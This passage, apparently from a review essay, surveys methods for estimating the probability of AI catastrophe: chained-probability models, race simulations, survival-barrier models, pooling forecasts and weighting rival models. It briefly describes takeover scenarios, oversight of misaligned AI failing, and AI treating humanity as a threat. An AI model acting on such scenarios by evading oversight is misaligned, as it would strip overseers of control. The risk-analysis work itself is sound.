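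A low estimate in 2015 may still have been reasonable. Keeping 50% for each of the first four stages and using the markets' 75% for the last two combined gives only 4.7%. But this is three times the original product, and the whole increase comes from estimating the last two stages as if Trump had already won several times.

The explanation blames three habits:

- People fail to update enough when they imagine that the earlier steps have happened. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought.
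- They treat optional steps as necessary. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the contested convention that Silver had listed as the sixth.
- They avoid extreme probabilities, so adding steps lowers the total even when a later step is almost certain.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as each is conditional on the earlier steps, so none of these is an error in the multiplication. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the fallacy and also works at MIRI, still advises against using the method at all, because even Silver got it wrong.

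Carlsmith replied that some arguments do need several things to be true. The chance that someone wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark eats them should be tiny, and listing the three events separately is the right way to see why. It takes skill to find the steps that an argument actually needs. If one hidden fact would make several steps likely at once, the modeller should make that fact a separate step. In Silver's case, that fact might have been that Trump was an unusually effective campaigner.

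Carlsmith also defended the three-step version of the argument, arguing that reasonable people can doubt its steps for different reasons and that three steps are too few to look like padding. He doubted that more than half of the risk came from routes outside the listed steps.

Soares's own answers implied 77% with three steps and 69% with Carlsmith's original six, even though Soares was trying to avoid the fallacy. Soares took the drop as a sign of not having adjusted enough. But it is much smaller than a fall from 12.5% to 1.6%, so someone willing to give probabilities of 95% and 100% can use a long chain without losing most of the estimated risk.

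The same dispute continues over newer estimates. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog estimated a 2.6% chance of extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI by listing five ways it might not happen:

| Way to avoid catastrophe | Chance, if the earlier ones fail |
|---|---|
| Nobody builds AI that could seize power | 10% |
| Ordinary training makes it safe | 70% |
| Better alignment methods make it safe | 70% |
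| People catch it misbehaving, shut it down and ban it | 60% |
| It isn't able to defeat humanity | 20% |

Multiplying the chances that each way fails gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. The blogger denied committing the fallacy, saying that each figure is conditional on the earlier ways having failed. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, replied that people can state this condition without adjusting enough for it. If both ordinary training and the best new methods have failed, AI is probably harder to control than anyone expected. Harms also thought the list missed routes to disaster, such as AI systems gradually outcompeting people.

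A model's structure can also bias the estimate upward. Harms imagined someone who divides the next century into years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving each one, just because 99% sounds reasonable. That implies a 63% chance of catastrophe over the century. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a short post by the pseudonymous TFD, similarly argues that slightly overestimating the probability of each of many separate routes to an outcome produces a large total. People seldom add up these probabilities explicitly, and may just say that there are many ways for things to go wrong.

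There is also evidence against trusting a direct estimate of the whole chain. In a 1974 passage quoted by Farnam Street, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that people tend to overestimate the chance that several events all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one does. They start from the probability of a single event and don't adjust far enough. Someone who gives each of six steps a 60% chance may guess 30% for the whole chain, when the product is 4.7%. Asking for the probability of each step separately avoids this mistake but allows the ones Soares described.

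### Froolow's race

After simulating Carlsmith's six steps, Froolow wrote a second essay about model structure. Froolow thought that people studying AI risk had put great effort into improving the inputs and very little into asking whether they had the right model. A search of the main online AI risk forums found only one fully specified structure, Carlsmith's.

That structure treats catastrophe as a series of weighted coin flips, with no account of when anything happens. But if researchers solve alignment in 2050, a disaster that would have happened in 2055 may never occur. A nuclear war in 2045 would prevent it too. Froolow therefore turned the calculation into a race between catastrophe, alignment and unrelated disasters. Each run of the simulation works like this:

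1. Use the average survey probabilities for the steps to decide whether an out-of-control AI would cause a catastrophe, and draw dates from the survey answers to decide when.
2. Draw a date for solving alignment. Respondents who gave no date count as believing that nobody will ever solve it.
3. Decide whether and when something else ruins humanity's future, such as a pandemic, an asteroid or a permanent totalitarian government. The model also allows for people using AI to cause a catastrophe on purpose.
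4. See which comes first, record the outcome and start again.

The estimated risk is the share of thousands of runs in which the out-of-control AI wins. The coin-flip version gave 9.8% and the race gave 6.7%, about a third lower. Froolow kept the probabilities of the steps fixed and varied only the dates, so that the simulation method in the first essay could not explain the drop.

The dates matter because the survey's median date for alignment, 2060, was a few years after its median date for catastrophe, which was between 2054 and 2057 depending on how Froolow asked. A model that used only these medians would always have alignment arrive too late. But about 20% of respondents expected alignment before catastrophe, and the race includes worlds in which they are right.

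Several assumptions contribute to the fall. The most important is that alignment is solved all at once, which eliminates the risk from out-of-control AI everywhere. In reality, one company might find a solution that its competitors ignore, or a method might stop working once systems become more capable. Froolow acknowledged that this definition of a solution may be too strict and tried versions with partial solutions, but left them out of the main result.

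The race model also assumes that alignment mainly takes time. In the model, delaying human-level AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because researchers had longer to solve alignment before the danger began. A delay would help less if researchers need advanced systems to experiment on, or if progress is limited mainly by money and talent. Froolow also noted that governments might increase or cut funding as the danger became clearer, but neither model includes such changes.

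Drawing the dates separately also mixes different people's answers, as the simulation in the first essay did. Suppose one respondent expects catastrophe in 2040 and alignment in 2050, and another expects catastrophe in 2060 and alignment in 2070. Both think alignment will come too late. But a program that mixes their dates will pair catastrophe in 2060 with alignment in 2050 in one run out of four, and those runs will end safely. Some respondents may also have allowed for progress on alignment when they estimated the original six steps, in which case the race counts that progress twice.

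Even if all the assumptions are right, part of the fall in estimated AI risk doesn't mean that anyone is safer. Froolow acknowledged that much of the reduction was risk that had shifted to other disasters, such as nuclear war. The chance that one of these destroys the world in 2045, for example, lowers the probability that AI destroys it later.

Froolow did not claim to have a better model than Carlsmith's for every purpose. The race model is more complicated, and its specific claims about dates give it more ways to be wrong. It also changes the estimate much less than the choice of average does in Froolow's first essay. Still, the second essay shows that adding one plausible feature to a model can change a risk estimate by a third without anyone revising a probability.

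### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start with survival too, but their structure is nearly the opposite of Soares's. They list four barriers, any one of which is enough to save humanity:

- **Technical plateau.** Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans research that would make it so.
- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
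- **Oversight.** Some of it does have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable it.

Catastrophe happens only if all four barriers fail, which the three philosophers compare to an accident passing through a hole in every slice of a stack of Swiss cheese. To get the risk, they multiply together the chances that each barrier fails, given that the ones before it have failed. They count extinction, near-extinction and a severe loss of human autonomy as catastrophes, and consider a period of a few thousand years.

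The table gives the chance that each barrier succeeds if the earlier ones have failed, for five imaginary people:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
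| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |

The pessimist thinks each barrier is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does. Over four barriers this becomes a factor of 9⁴, or 6,561. Someone who gives each barrier between a 5% and a 25% chance of success gets a risk between 32% and 81%. (The paper gives the lower figure as 24%.)

Cappelen and colleagues think the risk is at least 5%. If there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus saves humanity, alignment and oversight together still have to succeed more than 75% of the time to keep the risk below 5%. Cappelen and colleagues argue that each barrier faces serious problems. For example, a ban needs competing countries to cooperate, and AI systems may compete with people for resources.

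Their doubts about oversight resemble Soares's argument. Oversight counts as one barrier in the table, but it has to keep working for thousands of years while AI becomes more capable. A 0.1% chance of failure each year adds up to a 63% chance over a thousand years. So a model in which any one barrier is enough can include a barrier that itself needs everything to go right year after year, and the single figure in the table doesn't show for how many years.

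Dung thinks this approach tends to overestimate the risk, because it counts every way of surviving that the modeller has missed as a catastrophe. Carlsmith's approach has the opposite weakness, since it counts every missed route to catastrophe as survival. Dung proposes using the first approach for an upper bound and the second for a lower bound. If the lower bound came out above the upper one, at least one of them would be wrong.

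This works only if the estimates within each model are accurate. The moderate optimist's 6.25% isn't an upper bound on the real risk if alignment has a 90% chance of failing rather than 50%. The two models also have to cover the same outcome and period. Carlsmith's 5% covers only the period up to 2070, so it can't be paired with a figure that covers thousands of years.

In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their model gives an upper bound on the risk, and are willing to add a world of competing AI systems as a fifth barrier. But they doubt that they have missed much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. Some other reason is possible but would be surprising. However, people know the usual reasons for missing a party from experience,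 and they have no such experience of civilisations surviving the arrival of superhuman AI.

### Grossi's objections

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that the four barriers are less separate than they look. The best way to monitor very powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned, so a failure of alignment would also cause this kind of oversight to fail.

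The moderate optimist gives every barrier a 50% chance of success. Grossi supposes that half of oversight's chance comes from methods that need aligned AI. Once alignment has failed, oversight has a 25% chance of success and a 75% chance of failure, so the risk rises from 6.25% to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.4%. Banning powerful AI is also a crude way of controlling it. If a third of oversight's chance comes from aligned AI, a third from a ban and a third from everything else, only the last third remains once alignment and the ban have failed. Oversight's chance then falls to 16.7% and the risk rises to 10.4%.

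This doesn't change the formula, which already uses the probability that oversight succeeds given that the earlier barriers have failed. The criticism is that 50% is a poor estimate of that probability, even for someone who claims to know nothing. Harms warned about this mistake, and here it occurs in a model with only four parts.

Grossi's replacement figures come from the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to prefer one. Grossi acknowledges that the principle is controversial, and here the answer depends on whether someone divides oversight into two kinds or three. Alignment could also succeed in some AI systems and fail in others. Cappelen and colleagues mention research into using weaker, trusted AI systems to check stronger ones, which could still work when some of the stronger ones are misaligned.

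Grossi's second objection is that some ignorance can't be turned into a probability. Economists sometimes call this uncertainty, as distinct from risk, where the odds are known. Suppose the moderate optimist adds a fifth barrier called "other ways to survive" and gives it a 50% chance, which halves the risk to 3.1%. If this category turns out to contain four separate ways to survive, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.4%. The optimist knew too little to choose between the two figures, and Grossi concludes that the model can't give a specific probability of catastrophe, or even a range.

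That conclusion is too strong if the model is only meant to give an upper bound. An extra way to survive can't raise the risk above the chance that all four original barriers fail. But Grossi's example undermines any claim that 6.25% is the best estimate, and it leaves the risk with almost no lower limit.

Trying to put up one barrier can also weaken the others. In one of Grossi's scenarios, a frightening accident persuades governments to restrict AI, and research loses its funding. Powerful AI still arrives, mostly by improving itself, but by then the methods for controlling it are years out of date. It may also treat humanity as a threat because it has learned that people tried to prevent its existence. Grossi compares this to nuclear power, where accidents may have discouraged the research that would have produced safer reactors.

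The four-barrier model uses a single probability for the failure of a ban, whether governments never tried to impose one or tried and failed. To represent Grossi's scenario, a modeller would have to separate those two cases and re-estimate the probabilities for alignment and oversight in each.

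## How are differing estimates and rival models combined?

The best way to combine estimates of AI risk may be different for people and for models, because two experts who disagree may each know something the other doesn't, while two models with contradictory assumptions can't both be right. Most of the research on averaging is about people.

### Pooling people's estimates

Suppose *n* judges give the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and somebody assigns them weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to one. The weighted arithmetic mean is

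p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

For the geometric mean of odds, each probability first becomes odds, oᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ). The pooled odds are

o = o₁^(w₁) × o₂^(w₂) × … × oₙ^(wₙ)

and the pooled probability is o / (1 + o). Setting every weight to 1/*n* gives the simple versions from the first section.

The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* begins with two experts who give a claim probabilities of 1% and 10%, and a reader who doesn't know which to trust. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. The essay favours the arithmetic mean, but there is a serious case for either.

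The main theoretical argument for using the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether experts update on new evidence before or after pooling their estimates. Suppose one expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% and another at 50%. Then an incident happens that both consider three times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Each expert should triple their odds, which raises the two estimates to 25% and 75%. The geometric mean of the new odds is 1, or a probability of 50%. Pooling the original estimates gives 25%, and tripling those odds also gives 50%. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives 50% if updating comes first but 56% if pooling comes first. Statisticians call this property of the geometric mean "external Bayesianity", because the group behaves like a single person who updates correctly.

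Defenders of the arithmetic mean reply that the incident is also evidence about the experts. If the first expert gave it a 36% chance of happening and the second gave it 60%, the second now deserves more weight. Weighting the experts in proportion to those figures, at 0.375 and 0.625, makes the arithmetic mean of 25% and 75% equal to 56%. Pooling first gives the same result, so the arithmetic mean is also consistent if the weights change with the evidence.

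The arithmetic mean also keeps the probabilities of a set of outcomes adding up to 100%. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One expert gives them 90%, 5% and 5%, and another gives them 5%, 90% and 5%. The arithmetic means are 47.5%, 47.5% and 5%. Pooling with the geometric mean of odds gives 41%, 41% and 5%, which add up to only 87%. Scaling all three up to total 100% would raise the third above the 5% that both experts gave it. Anyone pooling the branches of an event tree this way would have the same problem.

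Another approach is to choose the combining method according to how forecasts will be scored. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who reports the estimate of one of the two experts above at random, either 10% or 50%, has an expected score of 0.53 if the event occurs and 0.13 if it doesn't. Reporting the arithmetic mean, 30%, lowers both scores by 0.04, and no other forecast guarantees a larger improvement. Under the logarithmic score, which treats 1% and 0.01% as very different forecasts, the geometric mean of odds, 25%, gives the largest guaranteed improvement.

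### The forecasting evidence

Forecasting records favour odds by a modest margin. In 2014, Satopää and colleagues compared pooling methods on the answers of 1,300 forecasters to 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. A later analysis covered 847 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Lower Brier scores are better:

| Method | All forecasts equal | More weight on recent forecasts |
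|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |

Switching from the arithmetic mean to an average of odds improved the score by 0.008. Keeping the arithmetic mean but giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the score by 0.016, so the choice of weights mattered more than the choice of average.

The geometric mean of odds may perform better partly because forecasters are often underconfident, as Metaculus users were before 2020. It tends to be closer to 0% or 100% than the arithmetic mean is, which offsets underconfidence. Some researchers correct for underconfidence directly by "extremizing", which means raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one. A power of 1.5 improved the pooled Metaculus forecasts, while 2.5 made their logarithmic score worse. For a pooled estimate of 5%, a power of 1.5 gives 1.2%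 and a power of 2.5 gives 0.06%. There is no record of past extinctions from which to choose the power.

The researcher Jaime Sevilla has argued for the geometric mean of odds as the default way to combine estimates. He would use it when informed judges have each considered all the evidence they know of, but would use the median if some are badly calibrated and he can't exclude them. For models with mutually exclusive assumptions, he recommends the arithmetic mean of their probabilities.

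### Ord's objections

Toby Ord doubts that any single way of averaging probabilities suits every purpose. Suppose one option is worth 10 for certain, and a gamble is worth 500 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Two experts put the gamble's chance of success at 10% and 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 using the arithmetic mean of their estimates, 5.05%, but about 5 using the geometric mean of odds, about 1%, so a person using the geometric mean would turn it down.

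If the second expert instead says one in a billion, the arithmetic mean barely changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls so far that the gamble would not be worth taking even for a prize of 500,000. Ord finds this crazy, given that one of the two experts still sees a 10% chance of winning.

Ord's next example counts against both averages. Two experts put the yearly chance that an institution fails at 10% and 0.1%, and a decision depends on how long it will last. The arithmetic mean implies about 20 years and the geometric mean of odds about 100. But the experts' estimates imply 10 years and 1,000 years, which average 505. Ord would therefore calculate the quantity that matters under each estimate, then average the results. The same applies to AI risk, where the yearly probability of catastrophe and humanity's expected survival time may need different averages.

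Ord's last example has three players, A, B and C, who are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king. The king wins. A and B look at their own cards and privately report the chance that C will win. Both say 50%. A player holding the king would have said 0%, so neither of them has it, and C is certain to win. Yet any ordinary average of the two reports is 50%. The right answer depends on what each expert knows and how their knowledge fits together, which a list of probabilities leaves out.

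Sevilla accepted that the method should depend on the situation, but he thought the card game was unusual because the experts' knowledge fits together so neatly. AI experts mostly read the same arguments and may differ only in how strongly they believe them. When they do hold separate evidence, perhaps because one has worked on containment and another on chip supply, it would be better to have them share what they know than to average their conclusions.

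### Weighting models

Suppose exactly one of several models, M₁ to Mₙ, describes the world correctly. A catastrophe can then happen in *n* ways that don't overlap: M₁ is correct and the catastrophe happens, M₂ is correct and it happens, and so on. The probability of each is the chance that the model is correct multiplied by the risk if it is. Adding them up gives

P(catastrophe) = P(M₁) × P(catastrophe | M₁) + … + P(Mₙ) × P(catastrophe | Mₙ)

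where the vertical bar means "given that". This is a weighted arithmetic mean in which each weight is the probability that a model is correct. Here is a case with three invented models:

| Model | Weight | Estimate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Middle | 0.4 | 5% | 2% |
| High-risk | 0.1 | 60% | 6% |
| Total | 1 | | 8.2% |

Nearly three quarters of the total comes from the model the modeller trusts least. Taking the weighted geometric mean of odds would give only 2%, but that method is unjustified here because, if the high-risk model is correct, the risk is 60% regardless of the other two models' low estimates.

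Cutting the low-risk model's estimate in the table from 0.4% to zero lowers the total only to 8%, while moving 0.05 of weight from the high-risk model to the low-risk one lowers it to 5.2%. Researchers should therefore spend much more time examining the case for the high-risk model than refining the low-risk one.

The formula fails if the models aren't rivals. Suppose one model gives a 5% risk from misaligned AI and another gives a 3% risk from people who misuse it. Both can be correct, so averaging them to 4% would understate the total risk. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 7.9%. Many real models are partial rivals, since they share some routes to catastrophe and differ on others. The weights must also add up to one, so a modeller who thinks every listed model could be wrong needs an extra entry for "none of these", with its own estimate.

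### The humble cosmologist

One essay tests whether it is a fault that an unlikely model can dominate the total. In its example, a journalist asks an imaginary cosmologist about a far-fetched danger, that the universe is a computer simulation and whoever runs it may switch it off. The cosmologist has no idea how likely this is but, when pressed, says the chance is above one in 10¹⁰⁰. He then spreads his belief evenly over the range, with 1% on each factor of ten, including 1% on a risk between 10% and 100%.

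The median of this distribution is 1 in 10⁵⁰. Its mean is 0.43%, or 1 in 230, and about nine tenths of that comes from the final 1%. The journalist reports in a headline that a renowned cosmologist predicts a 1 in 230 chance of shutdown, which appalls the cosmologist because he only meant that he didn't know.

In the essay's next example, the journalist has a machine that would certainly prevent a shutdown but has a one in 1,000 chance of destroying the universe. His arithmetic implies that he should switch it on. The essayist would refuse, and worries that averaging inflates the probability of dangers that nobody can disprove. Astronomers can count asteroids and show that a large impact this century is very unlikely. Nobody can do the same for a shutdown, so averaging gives it the higher probability.

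The averaging is correct, however. Someone who really believes there is a 1% chance that the risk exceeds 10% must put the overall risk above 0.1%. But saying "I don't know" gave the cosmologist no reason for that 1%, which came from his choice of a lower limit. Had he started at one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, with his belief again spread evenly over every factor of ten, the mean would have been one in 2,300.

The same goes for the weight of 0.1 on the high-risk model. If the modeller has studied that model and thinks it has a one in ten chance of being correct, it should contribute 6 percentage points to the total. If the modeller chose 0.1 only because a smaller weight seemed impolite to a rival, most of the 8.2% total comes from a weight that doesn't reflect their beliefs. A modeller can check by asking whether they would bet at nine to one against the model, or whether 0.01 would have seemed just as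 reasonable. With a weight of 0.01, and the difference going to the low-risk model, the total would be 2.8%.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

A very low estimate raises a different problem. In another of Ord's examples, one surveyor gives a holiday rental a 50% chance of collapsing each night and a second gives it one chance in ten trillion. A reader objected that good forecasters would almost never disagree so much unless one of them had seen the answer. Ord answered that scientists often calculate a probability such as one in a trillion and report it as their own estimate, without allowing for mistakes in the calculation.

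Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a correction. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument for an estimate is sound. The calculation gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The probability that people need is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. A careful reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The possible flaw therefore adds a risk of one in a million, so the corrected risk is about 1,000 times the report's figure. If the disaster happened, a flaw in the argument would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion event.

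A 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide soundness into three parts: the background theory is adequate, the model built from it is adequate, and the calculation is correct. Even the calculation can go wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The thesis that misquoted Carlsmith's six probabilities contains a harmless error of this kind.

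The correction can lower an estimate as well as raise it. Suppose each of the three models above has a 20% chance of resting on a flawed argument, and the modeller would put the risk at 5% without it:

| Original estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.3% |
| 5% | 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 5% = 5% |
| 60% | 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 5% = 49% |

All the estimates move towards the 5%, and the low estimate more than triples. Ord and colleagues developed the method for physics experiments with minuscule estimated risks, and they note that a tiny chance of error hardly affects a moderate estimate such as 10%. Arguments about future AI are much less secure than calculations in physics, so the chance of a flaw is large enough to affect moderate estimates too.

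The formula requires an estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed, which is even harder to make than the original estimate. Adding a second, independent argument makes the result depend less on that estimate. If two arguments both give a risk of 0.4% and each has an independent 20% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 4%, and the corrected risk falls from 1.3% to about 0.6%. Two arguments that rely on the same doubtful assumption would not have this benefit.

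### Inside and outside views in MTAIR

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes the MTAIR team's interactive version of Carlsmith's argument, which combines detailed models and broader considerations as if they were competing experts. The inside view estimates risk from the causal steps, while the outside view compares the case with similar ones. Users choose how much to trust their own probabilities, those of each of Carlsmith's reviewers, and the outside-view arguments. They then weight the inside view as a whole against the outside view. The outside view has a fixed weight of 1, so entering 3 for the inside view makes it count three times as much.

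The outside view draws on five comparisons. Advanced AI could be like a new species, and humans gained power over other animals through intelligence. It could also be like earlier predicted catastrophes, many of which never happened, partly because forecasters forget that people act on warnings. This century seems unlikely in advance to be uniquely important, though economic growth is unusually fast and can't continue at this rate for more than a few thousand years. The last two comparisons are with futurists' overall record and with predictions about transformative technologies, which have often exaggerated the technologies' impact.

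For each group of arguments, the user enters a number from 0 (no risk) to 1 (certain catastrophe). Suppose the inside view gives 9% and the outside view 1%. Their weighted arithmetic mean is 7% if the inside view gets three times the weight of the outside view, and 5% if the weights are equal. Research fellows who discussed the model at a workshop recommended equal weights, which would give the outside view more influence than the default did. Their reasons included that financial markets had not reacted to the prospect of transformative AI and that few outsiders had examined the arguments closely.

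Some of these comparisons don't fit the 0-to-1 scale well. Futurists are often wrong, which is a reason to distrust a detailed forecast but isn't evidence that the risk is near zero. This doubt belongs in the flawed-argument formula, as a lower value of P(A). A user can also count the same doubt twice. If a reviewer has already lowered their answers to Carlsmith's questions because they distrust long-range forecasts, a user who adds an outside view for the same reason will lower the total again.

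### Learning the weights from outcomes

Bayesian model averaging replaces hand-picked weights with weights that change as evidence arrives. After each observation, the modeller multiplies every model's weight by the probability the model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so they add up to one. Suppose two weather models start with equal weights, and one gives an 80% chance of rain tomorrow while the other gives 40%. If it rains, the weights become two thirds and one third. After ten rainy days with the same forecasts, the first model would have more than 99.9% of the weight.

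Weather forecasters can do this because they get a new outcome every day. Jackson and colleagues, in their report on a workshop of 22 experts, note that the method has given forecasters well-calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges than the raw collection of models did. They suggest AI risk modellers could take a similar approach. But they acknowledge that these catastrophes have never happened and that near misses are poorly documented, which leaves almost no data for the method to use.

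The lack of a catastrophe so far is also evidence for weighting the models, but it is weak. Suppose the estimates of 0.4%, 5% and 60% cover the next 45 years, and each model spreads its risk evenly over the period. After ten years without a catastrophe, the weight of the high-risk model would fall from 0.1 to 0.084. If all of that model's risk came after 2050, its weight wouldn't fall. Modellers could check more predictions if the models also covered smaller, earlier events, as a later section explains.

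### Climate models and shared parts

Climate science lies between weather forecasting and AI risk because its modellers have long records of past temperatures but are predicting a future with no precedent in them. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes several dozen groups around the world that each run at least one version of their own model. Nobody has identified the best model from historical data, and matching past data well has not been shown to mean predicting the future well. Studies therefore tend to include whichever models the groups submit, a practice one climate scientist called "model democracy".

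Weighting every model equally is a problem because some are near copies of others. *ClimateSet* (2023), a collection of climate model output for machine learning, reports that ACCESS-CM2 uses the same atmospheric component as the HadGEM3 models from a different institute. Other models are newer or finer-resolution versions of existing ones. The number of runs also varies, from one for some models to 97 for another, so a simple average over runs would mostly reflect the models with the most runs.

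*On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) warns that treating related models as independent gives some groups of models too much influence. Its solution is to keep only models that seem different enough from one another, based on their structure and shared components.

Carlsmith's six-step model, his three-step version, Froolow's revision, the MTAIR calculator and AMTAIR's network form a family because they all come from Carlsmith's report. Suppose all five gave 5% and one unrelated model gave 50%. Weighting all six models equally would give an average of 12.5%, while counting the five as one would give 27.5%. Agreement among the five would mostly reflect their shared origin. If Carlsmith's report left out an important route to catastrophe, all five would probably leave it out too.

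Climate modellers have often defended averaging by pointing out that the mean of several models' predictions fits past data better than the individual models do on average. Manski replies that this can follow from algebra alone. Suppose the true warming is 3 degrees and two models predict 4 and 6. Their squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5. The mean prediction, 5 degrees, has a squared error of 4. It beats the models' average score, as it must whenever they differ, even though both models are too high and the first is much better than the mean. An average of differing AI risk estimates would pass the same test, however wrong they all were.

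### The workshop's case for several models

Most participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe expected the field to need several models, partly because different questions require different models. A regulator who wants to know whether an AI system has crossed a risk limit needs a model that gives clear results near that limit. Someone choosing between safeguards needs a model that shows how each one interrupts the path to harm. A single model built for both purposes could distort the answer to either question.

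The other reason is that no group knows the right structure, so we can learn more from several imperfect models than from one elaborate model. The workshop did not settle how to combine their results. Jackson and colleagues list this among the field's research priorities, and they note that models of the same scenario are hard to compare when their architectures differ. Many current models cover only a few of the ways AI could cause harm, so their results may be lower bounds. Averaging a lower bound of 1% with a best estimate of 5% gives 3%, which is neither a lower bound nor a best estimate.

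Some participants wanted an equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which brings together the results of independently built models. They also saw risks in its need for consensus. Governments that prefer low estimates have pressured the panel, and AI companies would have similar reasons to play down the risk from their own systems.

### Publishing the range

Researchers don't have to average their models. Manski recommends that climate scientists keep every credible model and report what each one predicts, instead of merging them into a single prediction. In his view, researchers often give exact predictions because the public and their colleagues reward firm answers, even when the assumptions behind those answers are weak. Under his approach, researchers using the three invented models would report a risk of between 0.4% and 60%, with the assumptions that lead to each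 figure.

A range this wide is still useful if a further assumption can narrow it. Manski gives a medical example in which data from three doctors put their patients' survival rates at 40% to 70%, 20% to 60%, and 50% to 100%. If the true rate is the same for all three, it must lie between 50% and 60%, the only values that all three ranges allow. The narrower range is as credible as the assumption that the rates are the same. Ranges from AI risk models can be narrowed this way only if each is a bound on the same risk. A spread of experts' opinions isn't a bound, because the truth can lie outside it.

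Publishing the range also does not settle which models to include. A carelessly built model that gives 95% would widen the range as much as a carefully built one with the same estimate, whereas a weighted average could give the careless one a weight close to zero.

### Choosing an action without choosing a model

Somebody still has to act on the range, and decision theorists have developed rules for doing so without weights. Suppose a government can do nothing, require safety testing or impose a moratorium on advanced AI. Testing removes a quarter of the risk and has a cost that the government considers as bad as an extra 0.5 percentage points of risk. The moratorium halves the risk, but its cost is as bad as 10 extra points. The table adds the remaining risk and the cost together, so lower is better:

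| Policy | Low-risk model | Middle model | High-risk model | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 5 | 60 | 20 |
| Testing | 0.8 | 4.25 | 45.5 | 5.5 |
| Moratorium | 10.2 | 12.5 | 40 | 9.8 |

The maximin rule picks the policy with the best worst case. Here that is the moratorium, because every policy's worst case comes from the high-risk model and the other two models have no influence. The minimax-regret rule picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse a policy does than the best one available under the same model. If the high-risk model is correct, testing scores 45.5 and the moratorium scores 40, so testing has a regret of 5.5. This is testing's largest regret under any of the models, and the other policies have larger maximum regrets, so the rule selects testing. Manski and two co-authors have applied minimax regret to climate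 policy, weighing the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming.

With the weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the weighted scores are 8.2 for doing nothing, 6.7 for testing and 14.1 for the moratorium, so averaging also favours testing. But an implausible model can change the regret rule's choice. Adding a fourth model with a 95% risk would raise the largest regret for testing to 14.3 and leave the moratorium's at 9.8, so the rule would switch to the moratorium even if everyone thought the new model had only a one in 1,000 chance of being correct. A modeller who avoids weights therefore still has to decide which models are credible enough to include.

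When a decision can be split between options, the minimax-regret choice is often a mix. Suppose a funder can divide a budget between two lines of safety research. Spending everything on line A would cut the risk by between 1 and 5 points, and spending everything on line B would cut it by between 0 and 8. Choosing only A could forgo up to 8 − 1 = 7 points of risk reduction, and choosing only B up to 5 − 0 = 5. If the benefits grow in proportion to spending, Manski's formula puts 7/12 of the budget into B and the rest into A. Splitting the budget limits the loss from choosing the wrong line but rules out the best possible result.

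A decision is easiest when one option, like the government inspectorate in the first section, is at least as good as the others in every model. Jackson and colleagues think that this kind of agreement may matter more for decisions than getting the absolute risk right. A government can use it to choose between safeguards, but not to decide whether any of them is worth paying for. In the low-risk model above, for example, testing removes only 0.1 points of risk, at a cost equivalent to 0.5 points.

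## What do the most fully quantified risk models find?

Few models of AI risk quantify every step from what an AI system can do to the harm that results. The most detailed ones cover cybercrime. By their estimates, the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage from seven of nine kinds of attack, though the estimate for a single kind ranges from $9 million to $1.75 billion a year. A 2026 model of humanity losing control of AI estimates the probability by 2070 at 11.3% to 14.4%, a far narrower range, even though there are no past cases to draw on.

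### From attackers to annual damage

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, led the cybercrime project and published it in December 2025. Murray and colleagues describe its method in six steps:
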